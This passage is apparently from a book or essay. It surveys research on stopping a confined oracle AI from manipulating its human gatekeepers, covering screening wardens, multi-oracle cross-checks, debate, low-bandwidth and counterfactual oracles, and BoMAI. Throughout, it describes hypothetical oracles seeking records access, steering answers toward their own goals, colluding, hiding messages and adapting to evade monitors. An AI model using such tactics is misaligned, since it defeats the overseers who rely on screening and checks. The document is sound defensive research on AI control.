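A screening system doesn't get tired, and it can read every message the oracle writes. The hospital could let the system block or rewrite answers before the chemist sees them, or have it watch her conversation with the oracle and advise her, leaving the decision to her. The hospital could also put the same question to several AIs and compare their answers, or have two of them argue in front of her.

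### Blocking and rewriting

If a screening system blocks the oracle's plea for the link to patient records, the chemist never has to resist it. The system doesn't need to understand chemistry, because she asked about antibiotics and it can block any answer that mentions network connections, the hospital's records or the oracle's own situation. This crude rule will sometimes block an honest answer, but it leaves the oracle few ways to manipulate her.

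A system that rewrites answers could cut a page of argument down to "compound 7, because it was the most active in the tests". That would remove the oracle's choice of words and most of the flattery and urgency, but the recommendation would remain. If the oracle chose compound 7 because of the factory's control software, the shorter answer is just as harmful.

How well screening works depends heavily on what the operators do after a block. Suppose the system misses 5% of manipulative answers, and the operators ask the oracle to try again each time it blocks one. After 14 attempts, the chance that a manipulative answer has got through is 51% (1 − 0.95^14). Each block also gives the oracle information about the screening, so its later attempts will probably succeed more than 5% of the time. If the operators ended the session after one block, the figure would stay at 5%, but every false alarm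 would end an honest session.

According to *LLM Wardens*, most existing safety systems filter what a model produces, monitor its reasoning or block dangerous actions. They typically look for direct hazards, such as a security flaw that a model has slipped into code. Manipulation is harder to define than a security flaw, and a system that blocked everything persuasive would also block good advice.

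### A warden that advises the reader

For this reason, Wachowiak and colleagues chose to test an advice-only system in *LLM Wardens*. Their "warden" is a second language model that reads the conversation. After each message from the AI, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a private note. It can't block anything or see the AI's private reasoning.

The researchers recruited 120 people online, and each made four decisions while talking to an AI. The AI was honest for two of the decisions, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal for the other two. Some participants had a warden throughout and others had none. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

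Without a warden, people did what the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, they did so 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the person's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Choosing a business strategy | A bold plan that the data did not favour | 38 points |
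| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points, not significant |

The decision about files is a small version of release failure, since the AI asks for more access than its task requires. The warden could point out that nobody needs a person's private files to build a website, and it could point to the arithmetic of the funds. It helped least in the hiring decision, where the adversary only had to talk up one candidate, which an honest adviser might also do. Wardens may work best when they have something definite to check.

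Using a warden to cut an adversary's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4% is a large improvement for such a simple measure, but it would not be enough for a gatekeeper who talks to the same AI every day. If each conversation were an independent attempt, an adversary facing a warden would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three conversations (1 − 0.696^3), about the same as its chance in one conversation without a warden.

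The warden also made people slightly too suspicious. When the AI was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. In the hiring decision, the warden too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment decision, it encouraged some people to worry about the worst case and treated honest advice about average returns as suspicious. The unnecessary warnings about files did less harm, because people usually offered something narrower, such as a single file, instead of refusing outright.

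False alarms would be a bigger problem at the hospital, where most of the oracle's conversations are presumably honest. In simulations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about adversaries as about honest assistants. Even at a ratio of three to one, if one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, only about 3 in 100 high-risk warnings would be correct. The chemist would soon discount them, as the guards at Y-12 discounted their alarms.

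Each participant had two manipulative conversations. In one of them, the adversary also received the participant's personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference to the adversary's success. The estimated effect ranged from a 19-point decrease in the hiring decision to a 20-point increase in the business decision, and the researchers acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

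They also ran simulations in which a language model took the person's place. In one of the 14 situations, a confined AI tries to talk its safety operator into giving it unrestricted internet access. Across all 14, the adversary succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A weak warden, no more capable than the model it protected, reduced this to 13.5%. A middling warden reduced it to 12.8%, and a strong one, as capable as the adversary, to 10.8%. The loss with honest assistants was larger than among people, at 14.8 points.

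In a further simulation, the adversary's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only signal a risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people who notice manipulation may still give in to it, so a warning should also tell the chemist what to do. But the simulated targets followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so we can't assume that explanations would help the chemist as much.

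Weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones, which is encouraging, but the gaps in capability between them were small. Within one family, for example, the weak model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the strong one was Claude Opus 4.6, both of which Anthropic sells for everyday work. We can learn little from the difference between these models about how a warden would do against an AI that could out-argue any human.

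The adversary also seems not to have known about the warden. Its published instructions don't mention one, the notes were private, and the simulated targets were told never to reveal them. The researchers report no test of an adversary that knew about the warden and could adapt to it. A confined AI would probably guess that something was screening its answers. It could spread its manipulation over many mild messages, or tell the chemist in advance that her security software flags anything unfamiliar. Because the warden reads the whole conversation, the AI could also write passages aimed at the warden.

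### Asking several oracles

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests putting the same question to several slightly different oracles that cannot communicate. To deceive the questioner, an oracle would then need all the others to tell the same lie. Armstrong thinks the method works best if the oracles have different goals and no information about each other's goals.

Oracles can tell the same simple lie without coordinating, as separate copies of one AI can. If three oracles wanted to mislead the hospital about its twelve antibiotics and each picked one of the eleven wrong compounds at random, the chance that they would all name the same one is 1 in 121. But every oracle that wants to write the factory's control software has the same reason to name compound 7. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hospital should grant the link, only one lie is possible,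 so all the oracles that lie will give the same answer.

Honest oracles will disagree too. If each of three oracles is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be right only 73% of the time. For most of the remaining questions, the hospital will get conflicting answers, and it can't test every compound to settle them. Armstrong himself thinks such checks and balances are probably too uncertain to rely on.

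*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) takes cross-checking much further and removes people from the process. Many superintelligent AIs are kept in separate boxes and can't communicate with people or directly with each other. They can only submit certain kinds of document to a shared record.

To get out, an AI first asks for changes to its own software or hardware, which the other AIs approve or reject. When it considers itself aligned (roughly, that its goals are good for humanity), it submits a proof, and outside monitors attach a description of its current state. The other AIs judge the proof without seeing each other's verdicts. Correct verdicts raise an AI's reputation and wrong ones lower it. The AI that submitted the proof gets out if its own reputation is high and several AIs with high reputations accept the proof. If the others find that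 an AI has hidden a message in a document, the protocol destroys that AI.

No person judges the proofs, so to determine which verdicts are correct, the protocol uses the majority view of the largest group of AIs that keep agreeing with each other. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was.

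The mathematics assumes that honest AIs make occasional independent mistakes. If each is wrong on a fraction ε of the documents, two honest AIs agree with probability (1 − ε)^2 + ε^2, which is 82% when ε is 0.1. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. For n AIs that have judged m documents, the chance of failing to pick out exactly the honest group is then at most

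n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ^2),

where γ is the error that we allow in measuring how often two AIs agree. It must be less than half the gap between 82% and 50%. With ten AIs, 200 documents and γ = 0.15, the chance of failure is at most about 1%.

This guarantee depends on the assumption that dishonest AIs agree only by chance, which is very doubtful. The verdicts are "accept" or "reject", so two AIs that accept everything agree every time. If six of the ten AIs did this, they would form the largest group, and the protocol would treat their verdicts as the truth. A subtler AI could judge 199 documents honestly, lie only about an ally's proof, and still agree with the honest AIs about 82% of the time.

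Negozio argues that isolated AIs could not settle on the same false meaning of "aligned", because there are infinitely many to choose from. But each AI could easily think of the policy "accept whatever helps one of us get out". His argument relies on the AIs being very different, and he does not try to explain how to make them so. He admits that keeping many superintelligent AIs in boxes raises the chance that at least one escapes. If each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of ten escapes would be about 9.6%.

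The Multi-Box Protocol protects people from manipulation by having no human read the AIs' answers. It gives release authority to the AIs instead, and it is no use to a hospital that needs an answer about antibiotics.

### Different AIs, the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

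Two models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more mistakes. A hospital could reduce the problem by using oracles from different developers. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed, so the most accurate oracles may be the least useful for checking each other.

If three oracles were all wrong about the antibiotics, and each pair named the same wrong compound 60% of the time, all three would name the same one at least 40% of the time, far more often than 1 in 121. The value of c in the shared-weakness formula for panels would be high.

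Having several models vote on an answer doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

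*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With r = 0.77, three models are roughly equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models can't raise that above 1.3. With r = 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd to nearly 5. A hospital that wants a different opinion might therefore get more from two extra chemists than from a dozen extra models.

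These were honest mistakes, but an AI that lies can choose what to lie about, so oracles with conflicting goals might still contradict each other where honest ones would share an error. But the results show that we can't assume oracles are independent just because they have different names and makers.

Shared mistakes also affect a single screening system. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. If a weak system screened a much more capable oracle's answers to chemistry questions, many of its alarms would be about correct answers.

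### Making two AIs argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different use of a second AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides who won. At the hospital, one AI might argue for compound 7 and another for compound 4. The second would have a strong incentive to point out that compound 7 needs the control software, which the first would have an incentive to leave out. Debate could therefore help against answer failure, which a system that only looks for pleas and flattery would miss.

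The theoretical argument for debate comes from the study of how hard problems are for computers. In this argument, the judge is a computer with limited time ("polynomial" time, which grows only moderately with the size of the problem). If one adviser gives this judge an answer and a proof short enough to check, the judge can settle the questions in a class called NP. With two debaters who both argue perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

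A second debater can make a claim easier to check. For example, to prove that White can always win from some position in a board game, a single adviser would have to show a winning reply to everything Black might do, and nobody could check that many variations. In a debate, one AI plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to see who wins that one game. If both play perfectly, White will win only if the claim is true.

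The same method can narrow down a scientific dispute. Suppose the case for compound 7 rests on a 1,024-step calculation, and the opposing AI says one step is wrong. In each round, it says which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the chemist can check it herself.

This requires the opponent to find the mistake and the chemist to recognise it. An AI might produce an argument so tangled that neither debater can find the flaw, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists obfuscated arguments among several further issues a full safety case for debate would have to address. It tests only whether debate helps a weaker judge on questions with checkable answers. Debate also requires both AIs to try to win, because if both secretly favour compound 7, the one that argues for compound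 4 can lose on purpose.

Experiments with people give debate some support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. Among people who held mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a single adviser argued against their initial beliefs.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged the experiments so that about half the participants began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides in three short turns each. The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could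 easily be due to chance.

Debate moved people toward the right answer, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance, and no hospital should decide on the link with a judge that unreliable. A hospital could do somewhat better by using several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which fits the earlier suggestion that gatekeepers should vote before they meet.

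Using an AI as the judge would spare the chemist from reading the debate, but AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A hospital would have to test its own judge to know whether debate helps or harms accuracy.

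The method also assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether slanted presentation can cancel out the advantage this gives the honest side. They had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. When one side slanted its presentation, the verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only slanted debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric might have less effect, though an AI that had practised on human judges might be more persuasive.

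Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the debaters should submit their arguments at the same time, as they did in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The hospital could therefore ask the chemist to write down which measurement decided her verdict, though Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that directing people's attention in this way would make them more accurate.

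### When checking makes people more confident

A simpler method than debate might be to ask the oracle to help the chemist check the oracle's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) with 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language.

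For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Some also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

The list didn't help. People who received it got 73% of the answers right and the others got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 itself got 75% right, so a person who accepted all its answers would have done at least as well as the average member of either group. The list failed partly because many of the suggestions were poor. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

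People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Many found nothing that contradicted it and took this as a reason to believe it. The research still helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But a chemist who spends 20 minutes checking compound 7 and finds no objection may end up more convinced of a bad answer than if she hadn't checked.

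Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran. Across their debate and group experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after reading the debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of the judgments were that confident. Confidence may have been a better guide here because a debate includes somebody whose job is to look for objections, whereas the freelancers had to find them alone.

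Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could chat with a language model outscored both unaided people and the model. On factual questions, people were right more often after shorter conversations, and most often when they had no conversation. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

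Deferring to the oracle on unfamiliar questions can produce high scores without any oversight. Suppose a chemist knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her a score of 70%. The oracle is right 75% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and defers on the rest, she will be right 85% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75). She outscores the oracle without catching any mistakes in the answers she accepts. A deceptive oracle could mislead her on the questions where she defers, which are the ones she needs it for.

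Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple protocols and that their results provide little evidence about better ones. They propose that a protocol should do better than a person who simply trusts the AI, which is still a good standard for any screening design.

### Who oversees the screening system?

A screening system much weaker than the oracle may miss the oracle's manipulation or be manipulated itself. One as capable as the oracle is about as hard to trust, so the hospital would want a third system to oversee it. Adding more systems doesn't solve this problem unless the hospital has independent grounds for trusting one of them.

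A capable adviser could itself manipulate people. Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and its mistaken warnings about honest advice changed some people's decisions. A warden with its own goals could give false warnings on purpose, and the chemist would think they were protective.

The hospital could limit a capable screening system to "pass" or "block". It then couldn't argue with anyone, but it might still control the result. If the operators let the oracle try again after each block, the screening system could block every compound until the oracle named the one it preferred. The screening system should therefore see only one answer per question.

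The best reply to the regress is that judging can be easier than persuading. Most people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. If the same is true of manipulation, the hospital can use a screening system that is too weak to be dangerous and still expect it to catch a stronger AI. The results for the weak wardens support this, since they cut the adversary's success by 21 points although they were no more capable than the models they protected. Part of the benefit may come from looking for manipulation. Telling the target models to be on their guard, without giving them a warden, also worked well, although several wardens did better.

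Manipulation is easiest to detect when it leaves visible signs, such as pressure, a contradiction or a request for more access than the task needs. A small, well-tested system could reliably notice that an answer about antibiotics includes a request for the link to patient records. A sudoku solution can be checked against the puzzle's rules, but no such rules exist for deciding whether compound 7 will lead to a factory running code that nobody understands. If the same system finds nothing wrong with the answer "compound 7", the chemist has learned almost nothing about whether to test it.

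## Restricting the answers and removing the reward for manipulation

The hospital can refuse to accept long written answers instead of searching them for manipulation. The oracle's reward can also be changed. Designers often train an AI to maximise a reward, a number they give it for doing well, and they can set that reward so that the oracle gains nothing by swaying the chemist.

### Answers too short for an argument

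Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits. One bit allows two possible messages, and each additional bit doubles that number.

| What the oracle may send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of twelve compounds | 12 | 3.6 |
| A probability in whole per cent | 101 | 6.7 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 294 words of English, at about one bit per letter | about 10^450 | about 1,500 |

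With only one or two bits, the oracle can't describe dying patients, flatter the chemist or answer her doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI became less persuasive when they held it to human speed and length, and a limit of one or two bits is far stricter. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong expects that an oracle with only three possible answers would take considerably longer to manipulate anyone. He thinks more detailed answers are riskier, though they may save follow-up questions. The saving can be large, because the oracle can reply in 4,096 ways (2^12) if the chemist asks "yes or no?" about each of the twelve compounds, but in only twelve ways if she asks it to name one.

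A short answer can still persuade if the question contains the argument. Suppose the chemist asks, "Would fewer patients die if you had the link?" If the oracle answers "yes", she will supply the reasons herself. Someone other than the chemist should therefore approve the questions and reject any about the oracle's own situation. The hospital should also deliver answers at fixed times. If the oracle could choose which second of an hour to reply in, its timing would carry almost 12 more bits of information.

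Limiting the length of the answer cannot stop the oracle from naming the wrong compound, because any limit that allows the right answer also allows the other eleven. If the oracle favours compound 7 because of the factory's control software, it needs 3.6 bits to name that compound, as many as an honest oracle would need to name the right one.

The content of the list therefore matters as much as its length. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one message would let it do so. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can only choose from a list that leaves out every such message. The operators might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, though it is hard to see how they would make that estimate.

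The hospital can judge its list of twelve compounds more easily by asking what would happen if an enemy chose from it. If the worst result is a wasted trial, the hospital can use the list no matter how clever the oracle is. If one choice could lead to a factory that runs on the oracle's code, the hospital should remove that compound or refuse the code.

Messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that any 5-bit message is safe, but that the operators' question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle can send only 32 different messages, but together they can send 1,024. If the operators can verify the first half of the answer, they can reward and shut down the first oracle before they consult the second. If they can judge only the complete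 answer, each oracle could contribute half of a message that frees both oracles.

A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about its total reward. The design therefore needs an oracle that cares only about the reward for its current answer. Resetting its memory doesn't make it care less about later rewards.

The low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own predictions come true, because people read the answer before they learn whether it was right. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss an oracle that picks, from a list, the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is (L − r)/(L − 1), where L is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it picked. With twelve companies, it earns 1 for picking the best, 0.73 for the fourth best and 0 for the worst. If investors buy whatever it names, it can earn a high reward by naming the company that its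 own answer would lift to the top.

They therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or stays silent. A question about a compound's effect on bacteria in a dish meets this condition, but one about the success of a clinical trial may not, because the hospital might assign its best doctors to the trial if the oracle recommended the compound.

### Answers that people can check

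People can check some answers without trusting the oracle, as they can check a completed sudoku. The chemist can quickly test whether compound 7 kills the bacteria, but not whether it is the best of the twelve.

Even a verified answer can serve the oracle's ends if several answers are correct. Suppose the hospital asks for a pump design that meets a written specification, and sixteen designs do. All of them pass the check, so the oracle has 4 bits of free choice and can pick the design that suits it. The hospital could remove that freedom by asking for the cheapest design, but then it would have to check that no cheaper one exists.

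When checking every answer would take too long, the hospital can use Armstrong's random checks instead. If a thousand checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 in 1,000. In general, n clean checks give a bound of about 3/n, so the hospital would need about 30,000 of them to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

The checks miss most rare lies, and they find only errors that the checkers can recognise. If the checkers recognise half of the bad answers, a thousand clean checks put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If the oracle tells only lies that no checker can recognise, a thousand clean checks put no upper bound on how often it lies.

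The hospital can improve its odds by checking before it acts and by checking more often when more is at stake. For example, it could check one routine answer in a hundred and every answer that would lead to a new factory, though the factory answers are also the hardest to check.

### A reward only for unread answers

An oracle that earns its reward by pleasing people has a reason to manipulate them. Armstrong warns that human feedback trains an AI in social engineering, because the AI learns which replies bring rewards and studies the people who give them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, never rewards an answer that somebody reads. It works as follows:

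1. The chemist asks about something that a machine can measure later, and the oracle answers.
2. A random process that the oracle can neither predict nor influence decides whether to erase the answer. Here the chance of erasure is 1%.
3. If it spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does the chemist read the answer.
4. If it erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

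The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true outcome and S is a score for accuracy. The indicator I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S must be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the average outcome it expects. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)^2.

Suppose the hospital asks how many patients its infection ward will have next month. If nobody reads the answer, the number will average 40, with a standard deviation of 5. If the staff read "40", nothing changes. But if they read "60", they open extra beds and admit milder cases until exactly 60 are full. The score is 100 minus the squared error.

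| Answer | Expected score if unread | Expected score if read | Expected reward with 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 60 | −325 | 100 | −3.25 |

An oracle scored on answers that people read would say 60, because it can predict a full ward more exactly than it can predict illness. The counterfactual oracle says 40, because its expected reward is 0.01 × 75 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.75 for that answer and 0.01 × (−325) + 0.99 × 0 = −3.25 for 60. The answer's effect on the staff doesn't change the expected reward, because the reward is zero whenever they read it. This would hold even if the answer could persuade the whole hospital to grant the link, since the oracle's reward is settled and the oracle has shut down before anyone reads the answer.

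*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as switching between two modes. In one, people read the answer, so the oracle can influence the world but has no incentive to. In the other, the oracle has that incentive, but nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same explanation with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual state of the world to the reward.

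The oracle must not be able to determine in advance which mode it is in. If it could determine that people would read the answer, it would have no incentive to be accurate, because every answer would earn zero reward.

A low erasure rate doesn't change which answer earns the most, but it slows learning. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so at 1% it would need about 50,000 questions to learn from 500 outcomes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. The hospital could then read every answer, but the accuracy of the answers would depend on how well the AI can model a world in which nobody reads them.

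### Where the counterfactual oracle breaks down

The scheme works only if somebody can measure the outcome after an erasure. As Armstrong and O'Rourke note, the question "will this medical treatment work?" produces a useful answer only if people test the treatment after the answer is erased. A hospital that can afford to test only one of twelve compounds could still use the scheme. It could ask for a predicted cure rate for each compound and, after an erasure, test one compound chosen at random and score only that prediction. The oracle would still do best by predicting all twelve honestly.

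No trial of the drug would reveal a hidden function in the factory's software, though, so the hospital could not use such a score to reward an honest answer about the software. Slow outcomes are also a problem. If the chemist asks what side effects will appear after ten years, the automatic system has to wait ten years to score an erased answer. Both the system and the source of its data must resist tampering throughout that time.

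The hospital also has to do without the erased answer. Its staff will be tempted to ask a second oracle, especially if the question is important. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle might predict it. People would then be reading an answer after all, and the second oracle's answer could affect the outcome that the first is rewarded for predicting.

Some answers become false when people read them. To show this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its normal profit, which followed a simple rule. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would normally earn 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6). The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions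 but not for published ones.

An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would announce 10.5 for the same company, and it would be right (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle's error results from removing the incentive to inflate predictions. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic well, but it doesn't test whether the method prevents manipulation, because a network that outputs one number would not manipulate anyone.

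*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Once the chemist has read it, it is no longer true that nobody will. The alternative is to ask for an answer p that is still correct after people have read it:

P(event | people have read the answer p) = p.

A question may have several answers that would each be accurate once given. Suppose the hospital asks whether a drug will run short. If the oracle answers 5%, nobody hoards and the chance is 5%, but if it answers 90%, every pharmacy hoards and the chance is 90%. By choosing between these answers, the oracle sets the chance of a shortage. The counterfactual oracle has no such choice, because it has to predict what would happen if pharmacies heard nothing.

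How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the question. An oracle might predict an 80% chance of an outbreak if nobody reads its warning. That prediction is useful if it leads the hospital to prevent the outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify risks, since people want to prevent the harms it predicts. The prediction would be less useful to a hospital that needs to know how many beds to staff after everyone has read the forecast.

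The most serious weakness is that the oracle might not pursue the reward. Designers can choose the number they train an AI to maximise, but the trained system may pursue something else that happened to score well in training. If its goal is to write the factory's software, it gains nothing from unread answers, but it can use the 99% that people read to influence them. An oracle that pursued rewards in later episodes could also have a reason to influence people now.

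The erased answers offer some protection because they double as random checks the oracle can't predict. But with 1% erasure, a thousand questions yield only about ten checks. If all ten find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 26%.

### An operator locked in with the AI

Many useful questions, such as which research plan is most promising, have no answer that a machine can score. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a design in which a person gives the reward and the AI can earn it only at certain times. They call the design BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The AI is "myopic" because it tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode.

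BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room. If the operator presses a button to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining step. The episode also has a time limit.

In an episode of ten steps, the AI can receive a total reward of at most 10. If it persuades the operator to leave after four steps and connect it to the hospital's records, it can receive at most 4, because anything it might gain from the connection comes too late to count. It therefore does better by keeping the operator in the room and satisfied.

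A human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses the AI's actions in some episodes, more often when the AI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of the mentor taking over shrinks towards zero.

The safety theorem concerns what the AI believes about its reward. The computer stores each reward in its memory, so the AI might come to believe that its reward is the stored number, no matter who puts it there. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the number, and the locked door alone doesn't prevent this.

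To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues bias the AI against world models that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells divide the starting weight by 1,024. A model can use less memory if it represents the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and an AI that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to try to change it.

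They call a model "benign" if the rewards in an episode do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode cause. The theorem states that

lim(β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the AI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

If the designers make the penalty on memory severe enough, they can bring the probability that the AI eventually stops having ambitions outside the room as close to 1 as they like.

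The theorem assumes that the AI includes the true model of the world and the mentor's true way of acting among the possibilities it considers, that the room does not leak, and that nobody tampers with the computer. The most contestable assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping track of the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory, which is plausible but not proved.

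In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer preliminary evidence. They compared AI systems that had done well in ten simulated environments and found that larger environments tended to need wider neural networks. Eight units were enough for a pendulum described by 3 numbers. Two walking tasks, each described by 24 numbers, took 400 and 1,600 units, so difficulty matters as well as size. They do not claim to have settled the question. A direct test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it.

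The theorem also gives no date by which the AI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues think the AI would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, before it knew enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans, but they acknowledge that this argument is informal. No one could build BoMAI as they define it, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

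### After the door opens

The operator eventually leaves the room, remembers what the AI wrote, and acts on it. If the theorem holds, the AI hasn't tried to plan those actions, but it hasn't tried to make them safe either.

BoMAI still has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator inside the room. Its reward depends on that person's judgement, so a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one if the operator can't tell them apart. It could flatter the operator or invent an emergency to keep them from leaving. The button offers little protection to an operator the AI has persuaded to stay, but the time limit still protects them.

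Suppose the operator comes out convinced that compound 7 is the best. BoMAI may have named it because it was the easiest compound to make a good case for. This differs from the answer failure described earlier, since BoMAI has no plan to write the factory's software. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception a fault that people can fix by trial and error. After discovering a deception, the operators can ask in the next episode for the best argument that a new proposal will fail, and gradually become better judges. This works if people notice bad answers before they do much damage. Compound 7 would probably fail in a trial, but a flaw in a widely used vaccine might show up too late.

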